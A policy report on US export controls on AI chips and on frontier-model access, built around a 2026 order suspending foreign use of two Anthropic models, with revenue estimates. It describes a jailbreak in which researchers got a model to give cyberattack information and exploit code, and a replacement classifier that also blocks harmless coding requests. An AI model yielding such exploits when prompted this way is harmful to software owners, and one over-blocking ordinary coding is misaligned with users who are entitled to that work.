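# Restricting access to frontier AI models compared with restricting chips: costs to the restricting country and effects on rivals

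## What do the three kinds of restriction limit, and how could each slow a rival?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few firms in the United States and China build them, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the Chinese firms behind with export controls, which require a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign destination or person. For most of that period the controls covered chips (the specialised processors that train and run AI models) and the machines that make them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used the same powers to restrict finished models, and for eighteen days required a licence before any foreigner could use two models from the American developer Anthropic. A government can also bar foreign researchers from the laboratories that develop AI models.

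Each restriction harms both the rival and the country that imposes it. Which one loses more depends on which inputs to AI development the restriction affects in each country.

### The inputs, and the money that pays for them

In *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) lists talent, capital, energy, data and computing power (compute) as the factors that will decide the contest between the United States and China, and expects compute to matter most. Researchers use compute for experiments to find out which designs and training methods work. They also use it for the training run, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The finished model then needs compute for inference, which means running the model to answer requests. Of these three uses, only inference earns money.

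The commercial argument about restrictions depends on companies reinvesting what they earn. A developer sells subscriptions and access through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. It spends that revenue, along with investors' money, on researchers and compute for the next model. A chipmaker puts part of its income into designing the next chip, which lets every developer who buys it do more training for the same money. The Internet Governance Project, a university research group that opposes the chip controls, makes this argument in a May 2026 post, drawing largely on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. The argument is that foreign sales pay for research and talented staff, so a country that forbids those sales deprives its own leading companies of money they need. The group concedes that Huang's view suits his company,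 though that doesn't make the view wrong.

The loop also has to supply more money each year. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half a year, so a developer who stays at the front for two years faces a bill four to twelve times as large. But the paper also notes that most commercial laboratories carry debts, relative to income, that few other industries would tolerate, so much of the money does not come from customers. Losing a dollar of foreign revenue to a restriction could therefore reduce training budgets by more than a dollar, if investors conclude that the market has shrunk, or by very little, if they keep lending.

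It is similarly uncertain whether chip restrictions reduce a chipmaker's sales. When buyers want more chips than factories can make, the chipmaker sells the chips barred from China to someone else, perhaps an American developer who would otherwise have waited, but when supply is ample, it loses the sale.

### What each restriction does to each side

A chip restriction limits the rival's compute, and therefore its experiments, training runs and capacity to serve customers. It works slowly, because the rival keeps the chips it already has and falls behind only as they age. The rival can also get around it through domestic chips, smuggling, rental abroad and methods that need less compute. The restricting country loses sales and leaves the rival's chipmakers without their strongest competitor in their home market. The Internet Governance Project expects this to speed up Chinese self-sufficiency.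 Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American restriction. His examples show that China can build an industry without being restricted, but they leave open whether restrictions speed it up.

Restricting models does not reduce the rival's training capacity. It takes a tool away from the rival's programmers and scientists, including those who build its own models, and it deprives its developers of material for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The American developer immediately loses foreign customers, who still want a model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because the developer publishes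 the weights. A ban covering only Chinese users gives a customer in Germany no reason to switch, but a ban covering all foreigners may send that customer to a Chinese supplier, and the revenue would then help fund the rival's AI development.

Keeping out foreign researchers protects know-how, much of it unwritten. The restricting country loses the researchers' work rather than sales, so the harm to its own research doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The excluded researchers keep their skills and may well take them to the rival.

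### Chips, rented chips, weights and access

Public argument often runs four transactions together. They differ in what the customer ends up holding.

| Transaction | What the customer gets | What a rival can do with it | What the supplier can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of chips | Hardware | Train and run any model | Very little |
| Rental through the cloud | Time on someone else's chips | Train and run any model while the lease lasts | Meter the use, end the lease |
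| Transfer of weights | A copy of one model | Run and adapt that model on its own hardware | Nothing |
| Access to a running model | Answers to requests | Use the answers, or train on them | Log, limit or stop the service |

The first two rows cover ways of supplying compute, and the last two cover ways of supplying a model. People most often misplace rental. The chips never cross a border, but a Chinese developer can train a model on them and keep the weights when the lease ends. The cloud company can refuse further training runs, but it has no control over a model that has already been trained. These arrangements can be large. The Internet Governance Project, relying on Reuters, describes a March 2026 project in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, worked with a Malaysian cloud company on about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

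Restricting one source of computing power also shifts demand to others. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) expect Chinese firms to rent less computing power if they can buy good chips, since ownership is often cheaper and does not depend on a supplier's continued permission. If the United States tightens restrictions on cloud access, they expect more smuggling or a move to cloud companies beyond the reach of US controls. Estimates of what any single control achieves need to account for these shifts.

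The distinction between access and weights is clearer, though not absolute, because an interface can leak information about the weights behind it. In January 2025, rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) required approved data centres to work out how fast each interface could leak this information, and to specially protect any through which all the weights could escape in six months or less. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, continuously. One person's chat session produces far less. Distillation also needs far less, because it copies the model's behaviour rather than its weights.

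### Licences, deemed exports and letters

BIS runs the licensing system. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code, and specifies which destinations require a licence for each code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse applications, so the requirement comes close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application, and some exporters will get licences.

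Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US controls if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. Since chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, the rule covers nearly all advanced production.

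A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's own country. An engineer from Shanghai who works in California may need a licence for a design file that an American colleague can open without one. A control on an item therefore also restricts researchers, with no change to immigration law. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the directive of June 2026 extended to foreign nationals in the United States. In the January 2025 rules, BIS restricted staff more directly. It told approved data centres not to give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo, and asked for extra vetting of anyone who had worked for a company from those countries.

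The Commerce Department can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item, without publishing a rule. Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, reports that BIS sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about products for China, and treats the directive to Anthropic as part of the same shift towards instructing companies individually. Other firms have no text to read in advance and no chance to comment. Mondaq expects more of these letters when developers release new models, and expects requirements to change at short notice as a result.

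### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS released the first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them from 17 November 2023, with the stated aim of making it harder for China to obtain technology that would modernise its military. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) changed the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and added more companies to the Entity List, the register of foreign firms that face special licence requirements. The most powerful chip that Chinese firms could still buy legally was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits.

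The AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was far more ambitious. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Exceptions allowed exports to companies from a list of close allies. Most other countries received allocations measured in total processing performance (TPP), according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. American cloud companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied list.

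The Framework also contained the first control on models themselves. A new code, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish them) that had taken 10^26 or more operations to train. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days of continuous running to reach that figure. To justify the control, BIS cited US intelligence assessments that advanced models could help in military operations, cyberattacks and the making of weapons of mass destruction. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could release a model's weights publicly without a licence but needed one to send them privately to a customer in most countries. The Framework limited who could train or hold a powerful model, but its conditions for approved data centres allowed API access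 and the rental of chips for inference, so almost anyone could still use one.

The Framework never took practical effect. Companies had 120 days to comply, and as that period ended in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, although accounts often call the announcement a rescission. According to Feith, the Framework had absorbed the older restriction on sales to Chinese companies outside China, so non-enforcement appears to have suspended that restriction too. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could then buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government said no Chinese buyer should have, until BIS declared on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

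Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. The administration blocked the H20 in April and allowed it again in July. On 8 December, as JD Supra (2026) recounts, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and its competitor AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. Chips below 21,000 TPP, and below a limit on memory bandwidth, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions:

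- the exporter certifies that the sale will delay no American order and divert no factory capacity from American users;
- shipments of a product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory tests samples of the chips before they leave;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

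These terms amount to an attempt to get the revenue from chip sales without the drawbacks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, claimed in BIS (2026) that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", a short version of the loop argument, while the first two conditions are meant to ensure that China gets only what American developers can spare. Tang and Tran doubt that the sales will win lasting Chinese customers, since Beijing keeps pressing its firms to buy domestic chips. They also complain, fairly, that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or just influence the conditions under which it develops. Feith reports that no H200 had reached China under the new policy by April 2026, and Chinese reluctance may explain that as much as American strictness.

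The latest change is a BIS (2026) rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, against using remote computing in third countries to get round the chip controls. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, companies from China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The Malaysian project with ByteDance would reach 48 times the threshold even if a B200 were no better than an H100. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) stresses that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such companies. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand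 and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries for which chip exports already needed a licence, with an exemption for American-owned recipients.

The rule seems to leave two gaps. First, it applies to data centres abroad, but a Chinese company can also rent chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed and which was before the Senate in June 2026, would give BIS clearer power over such rentals. Second, a company might avoid the limit by renting in small amounts. BIS adds up capacity across linked sites, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data. A single training run spread over several sites would link them. But inference splits easily into separate requests, so a company might serve its users from many unconnected rentals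 that each stay under the limit. Tang and Tran anticipated this problem in February. They argued that if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold has to come down about tenfold, and cloud companies then have to watch many lawful customers more closely.

The same rule rescinded the Diffusion Framework, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed code 4E091. At the end of 2026, BIS therefore has detailed published rules for chips, new rules for rented chips, and no code for model weights. It has restricted access to running models only once, by an order to one company. The November rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027.

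### Counting chips and switching off models

Chips are treated differently because they are physical goods. Few companies design advanced AI chips and fewer can manufacture them, so a government with influence over TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea controls most of the supply. Each chip has a rating, which lets officials set quotas and check them. Under the Diffusion Framework, approved operators would have reported twice a year how many controlled chips they had in each facility and how many had been lost, broken or resold.

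A chip control applies only when the chip is shipped. Tang and Tran consider it very difficult to verify what a buyer inside China does with a chip after that. Nvidia has written software that shows which country some of its newer chips are running in, and early location systems of this type are accurate to a few hundred miles. The software does not let Nvidia disable a chip, so if the US government regrets a sale, it can block later sales but can't use the software to shut off the chips already sold.

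A developer handles every request to its model on computers that it owns or rents, so there are no shipments or stocks to count, and it can refuse all requests at once. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that a producing state can take access away from an ally within days. Refusing only some customers is harder, because a customer can sign up through an intermediary in another country. In June 2026 Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the two models off for everybody. A developer also cannot recall the answers it has already given. Feith describes how a competitor sends a model systematic queries, stores the outputs and trains its own model on them. Whoever holds those outputs can use them to train as many models as their compute allows, whereas a smuggled chip adds only one chip to a rival's stock.

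## What happened when foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was cut off?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much heavier safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

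A week before the release, the White House issued an executive order on government review of frontier models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the review was voluntary and that the White House had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing.

### From the warning to the return of access

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) compiles this account from several outlets' reports. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, without reaching agreement.

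Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries the report from Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter.

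The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Some customers had built Fable 5 into their own products or used software that switched automatically to the newest Claude model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised these customers to trace every internal tool that might call the models and identify which foreign employees could reach the models through those tools.

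Talks went on daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for four days the public could not use it, even though foreign engineers at approved companies could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Lutnick also kept the right to change the requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

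On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found, which Anthropic says it does in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that in a letter that day, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

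The Commerce Department sent these letters privately, and the public has not seen the full text. The scope of the order is still fairly certain, because reporters who obtained copies have quoted the licence requirement, the exemption and the terms of the settlement. The reasons for the order are much less certain, because Lutnick gave none on 12 June and what the public knows comes from later statements by the parties and from unnamed sources.

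### The disputed reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on X. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and when Amodei refused, it reluctantly imposed the control. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before that about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true, if officials spent those hours discussing a technical flaw and mentioned national security only at the end.

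Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, disputed how serious the flaw was. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

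Anthropic later tested this claim against Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, a fact it had left out of its first statement. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

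Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but its account has some outside support. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought that Amazon's staff had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The comparison can't settle whether the same technique, used on a harder target, would have drawn out abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic says the technique exposed none. If that is right, the jailbreak gave China no ability that a Chinese model didn't already have.

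The day after the order, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different reason for it. The article cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company bars use of its products from within China. The 26 June letter mentions "diversion risks", the risk that an item reaches a forbidden user, but this is a normal consideration in any export licence and does not confirm that a particular group had gained access.

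If officials feared that a Chinese developer was copying Mythos through distillation, the order was an attempt to hold back a rival. If they were worried about the jailbreak, it was closer to a product recall carried out under export law. The settlement fits a recall better, because the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had made its promises and installed a classifier that blocks certain security requests. That classifier does little to stop a competitor from collecting the model's answers on everything else.

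Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

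The official's remark suggests a test based on what a model can do. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts this with a test based on what a model adds to the abilities adversaries can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 is relevant only under the second test, where it is a strong defence. Hoefer sees a serious case for acting on capability alone, because no government can take an ability back once it has spread, but he also warns that nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. The US government has not said which test it applied.

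### The limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced three new models and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, also citing Bloomberg, puts the number at 20 partners through Amazon's cloud service.

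OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, security teams and foreign partners. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release, which it expected within weeks. Meanwhile, it worked with the administration on a repeatable procedure.

The two cases have little in common legally. OpenAI agreed to a pre-release request to limit access, and the limit kept out most Americans as well as most foreigners. The models differed less in ability than in how officials treated them. OpenAI claimed that its largest new model, Sol, was competitive with an earlier preview of Mythos on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on software, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI avoided a sudden shutdown by showing its model to officials beforehand, and other developers will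 probably do the same. The result for customers abroad was similar in both cases, since they couldn't use either company's newest model.

### Is answering a foreigner's request an export?

The June order applied export law in a new way, to people who receive neither the program nor its weights. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies widely relied on this advice and that it was still on the BIS website in June. The House acted on the same understanding when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

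Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

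Neither the controls on "technology" nor the military-intelligence provision fits the order well. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied worldwide, including to a Canadian office worker. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that concern.

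*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes a more favourable view of the government's authority, finding it at least plausible. It considers what the government meant to control. Model weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would apply only to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. The government could also arguably control dangerous answers, because instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them reliably, which the two sides disputed.

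No court has decided whether the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground while the models were off. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, using a holding category for items it has not yet classified, so that developers would know in advance which models concerned the agency. By December 2026 BIS had published no such control.

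BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips similarly stretches the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a large exception to BIS's earlier advice that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, but the Act was still only a proposal when the rule came out. The department has therefore twice in one year acted as though its existing powers cover remote use.

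### What eighteen days can test

Some customers and staff responded within days of the shutdown, which makes it useful evidence of how they react when a government takes a model away. In France, presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI with electricity that someone else can unplug. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. These remarks show alarm, but cancelled contracts and resignations would be better evidence of a lasting cost.

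The case is an imperfect guide even to how a permanent ban on foreigners would affect customers. Some facts make the harm look smaller than a lasting ban would cause. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. Both sides also said they wanted it back quickly, which gave customers a reason to wait. The loss of American customers makes the harm look larger, because a developer able to check nationality would have kept them. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by the former export-control official William Reinsch, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls drove buyers towards foreign alternatives. Eighteen days would show little of that effect, because buyers need time to find a new supplier and suppliers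 need time to build a substitute.

The case cannot show whether restricting models delays a rival. Anthropic already barred users in China, so officially Chinese developers lost nothing. Any who used intermediaries could have collected answers from Fable 5 before 12 June and again from 1 July, and could have used Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in between. Developers take months to build a frontier model, and researchers estimate the gap between American and Chinese models in months, so a delay of a few days would fall within the margin of error. The same objection applies to the claim by CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Chinese competitors are gaining ground from the affair.

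## How much revenue do AI developers lose when model access is restricted?

A developer can lose money in three ways when a government restricts access to its models. It loses sales while the restriction lasts. Some customers switch to another supplier and stay there after the restriction ends. Investors may also become less confident in the company's future sales, and so invest less or demand more shares for the same money.

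The June shutdown probably cost Anthropic at most a few hundred million dollars in missed sales, which is little for a company of its size. A lasting loss of customers could cost many times as much, but nobody has measured such a loss.

### How much revenue comes from abroad

The best figures come from Anthropic's preparations to go public. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus, in which the United States accounts for nearly two-thirds of 2025 sales of almost $4.6 billion. Customers abroad therefore paid a little more than $1.5 billion, or just over a third. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If foreign and American sales grew at the same pace, about $11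 billion of that came from abroad.

Foreigners account for a much larger share of Claude's use than of its revenue. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 per cent of consumer usage came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But consumers bring in relatively little money. Subscriptions of every kind brought in $789 million in 2025, so even if foreigners had bought all of them, about half of foreign revenue would still have come from customers who pay by usage and can cut their spending overnight.

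The foreign share is only a rough guide to the revenue that a ban on foreigners puts at risk. The June order also barred foreign engineers at American companies, and a company that can't give a tool to its whole team may not buy it.

OpenAI is still private and has no public prospectus, though it may list its shares in 2027. Reuters' sources, cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), said OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. If OpenAI earned the same share of its revenue abroad as Anthropic did in 2025, about $17 billion of that would be foreign. This assumption is weak because OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does.

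Anthropic had already given up some foreign revenue by choice. Since September 2025 it has barred companies under Chinese control as well as users in China. Its run rate, which is revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a year, was then a little over $5 billion, so every 1 per cent of sales it turned away was worth about $50 million a year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based largely on the prospectus, estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026. At that level, 1 per cent is worth $800 million a year. Any estimate of the ban's cost in 2025 would therefore badly understate the cost of losing the same share of sales today.

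Some barred customers may still be using Anthropic's models. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 ($1.7 billion to $2.3 billion). That total would include Chinese-controlled firms that hide their ownership, as well as customers who broke other rules. If the estimate is sound, Anthropic would lose no more than this by keeping out every Chinese buyer it now serves unknowingly. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, and that China could restrict American models in return (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026).

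### What the eighteen days cost

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). That is about $129 million a day, or $2.3 billion over eighteen days. Sacra puts booked revenue for the second quarter at $11.555 billion, which is almost the same daily amount, $127 million. Sales were still climbing in June, so the eighteen-day total may have been higher, perhaps $2.7 billion if the run rate had reached $55 billion by then.

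Anthropic would have lost the full $2.3 billion only if every customer had stopped paying for everything. It kept all its other models on sale, so that figure is a very loose upper bound. If we assume the shutdown stopped a tenth of sales, the loss was about $230 million. Prices give some idea of whether that assumption is reasonable.

Developers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. In late 2026 Anthropic charged two and a half times as much per token for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, as for its next model down, Opus 5.5. If the ratio between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was similar in June, a customer who fell back on Opus 4.8 and sent it the same requests still paid Anthropic about 40 per cent as much. For Anthropic to lose a tenth of its revenue in this way, Fable 5 would have had to account for a sixth of all its sales, which seems high for a model that was only three days old.

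Subscribers accounted for little of the lost revenue. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reports that Anthropic was including the new models in paid subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have paid an extra usage fee. Those fees would have started around 23 June, about a week before the order ended. Before 23 June, Anthropic could lose subscription revenue only if people cancelled.

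The lost profit was smaller than the lost revenue. Axios reports that developers usually subsidise their most powerful models at first, so the order may have spared Anthropic some spending on a model that was earning little. The order also freed computing power, which a developer short of capacity can use to serve customers of its other models. Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity, since Sacra reports that its margin thinned in the third quarter mainly because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at higher prices.

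Part of the lost revenue would also have gone to resellers. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 through their cloud services, and Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the resellers' cut as an expense, so a dollar of lost cloud sales leaves it only about 84 cents worse off, before counting what it saves by not running the model.

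### What a lasting loss would cost

A small permanent loss of sales can cost more than a larger temporary one. At the May run rate, permanently losing 0.5 per cent of sales costs about $235 million in the first year, slightly more than losing 10 per cent of sales for eighteen days. The table compares several cases. The foreign share of one-third comes from the 2025 figures, and the other shares are assumptions.

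| Assumed loss | At the May run rate ($47 billion) | At the October run rate ($80 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of sales for 18 days | $0.23 billion, once | $0.39 billion, once |
| All sales for 18 days | $2.3 billion, once | $3.9 billion, once |
| A tenth of foreign sales, permanently | $1.6 billion a year | $2.7 billion a year |
| 30% of all sales, permanently | $14 billion a year | $24 billion a year |
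| All foreign sales, permanently | $16 billion a year | $27 billion a year |

A 30 per cent loss of revenue would be close to the worst case for Anthropic. Foreign customers supply about a third of its revenue, so they would have to cut their spending by nine-tenths. A permanent ban on foreign access to all of its models might cause a loss that large. A ban on only the newest models would reduce revenue less at first, because foreign customers could keep buying the older ones, but the loss would grow as rivals overtook those models.

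*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time. The five largest customers supply about a quarter of revenue, or 5 per cent each on average. Losing one customer of that size would cost Anthropic about $4 billion a year at the October run rate, many times the likely cost of the shutdown itself.

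### Have customers left?

Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, both warned of lasting harm. Reid told clients that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Chorzempa expected buyers to apply the lesson to OpenAI and Google too, and saw a big advantage for open models, because no government can withdraw them from a customer who has already downloaded them. Axios reported that companies were already reluctant to commit to one developer in case a competitor released something better, and now had another reason to spread their spending.

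Anthropic's contracts provide a rough test of whether restricting access discourages customers. According to Sacra, customers had committed to $10.8 billion of future purchases at the end of June and $13.8 billion at the end of September, so customers in general clearly kept signing contracts. But revenue grew faster than commitments. Commitments equalled about 85 days of sales at the second quarter's pace in June, and about 75 days at the third quarter's pace in September. Buyers may have become slightly more cautious, although a change in the mix of customers could produce the same result.

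Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that the damage "cannot be undone". He describes European customers who now want a fallback and many more American companies talking about open models. He also cites a Financial Times report that advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely next British prime minister, were drawing up a strategy to reduce dependence on large American technology companies. We would expect early signs like these before a real shift, but so far they are only conversations and plans. A company can prepare a fallback while buying as much from Anthropic as before.

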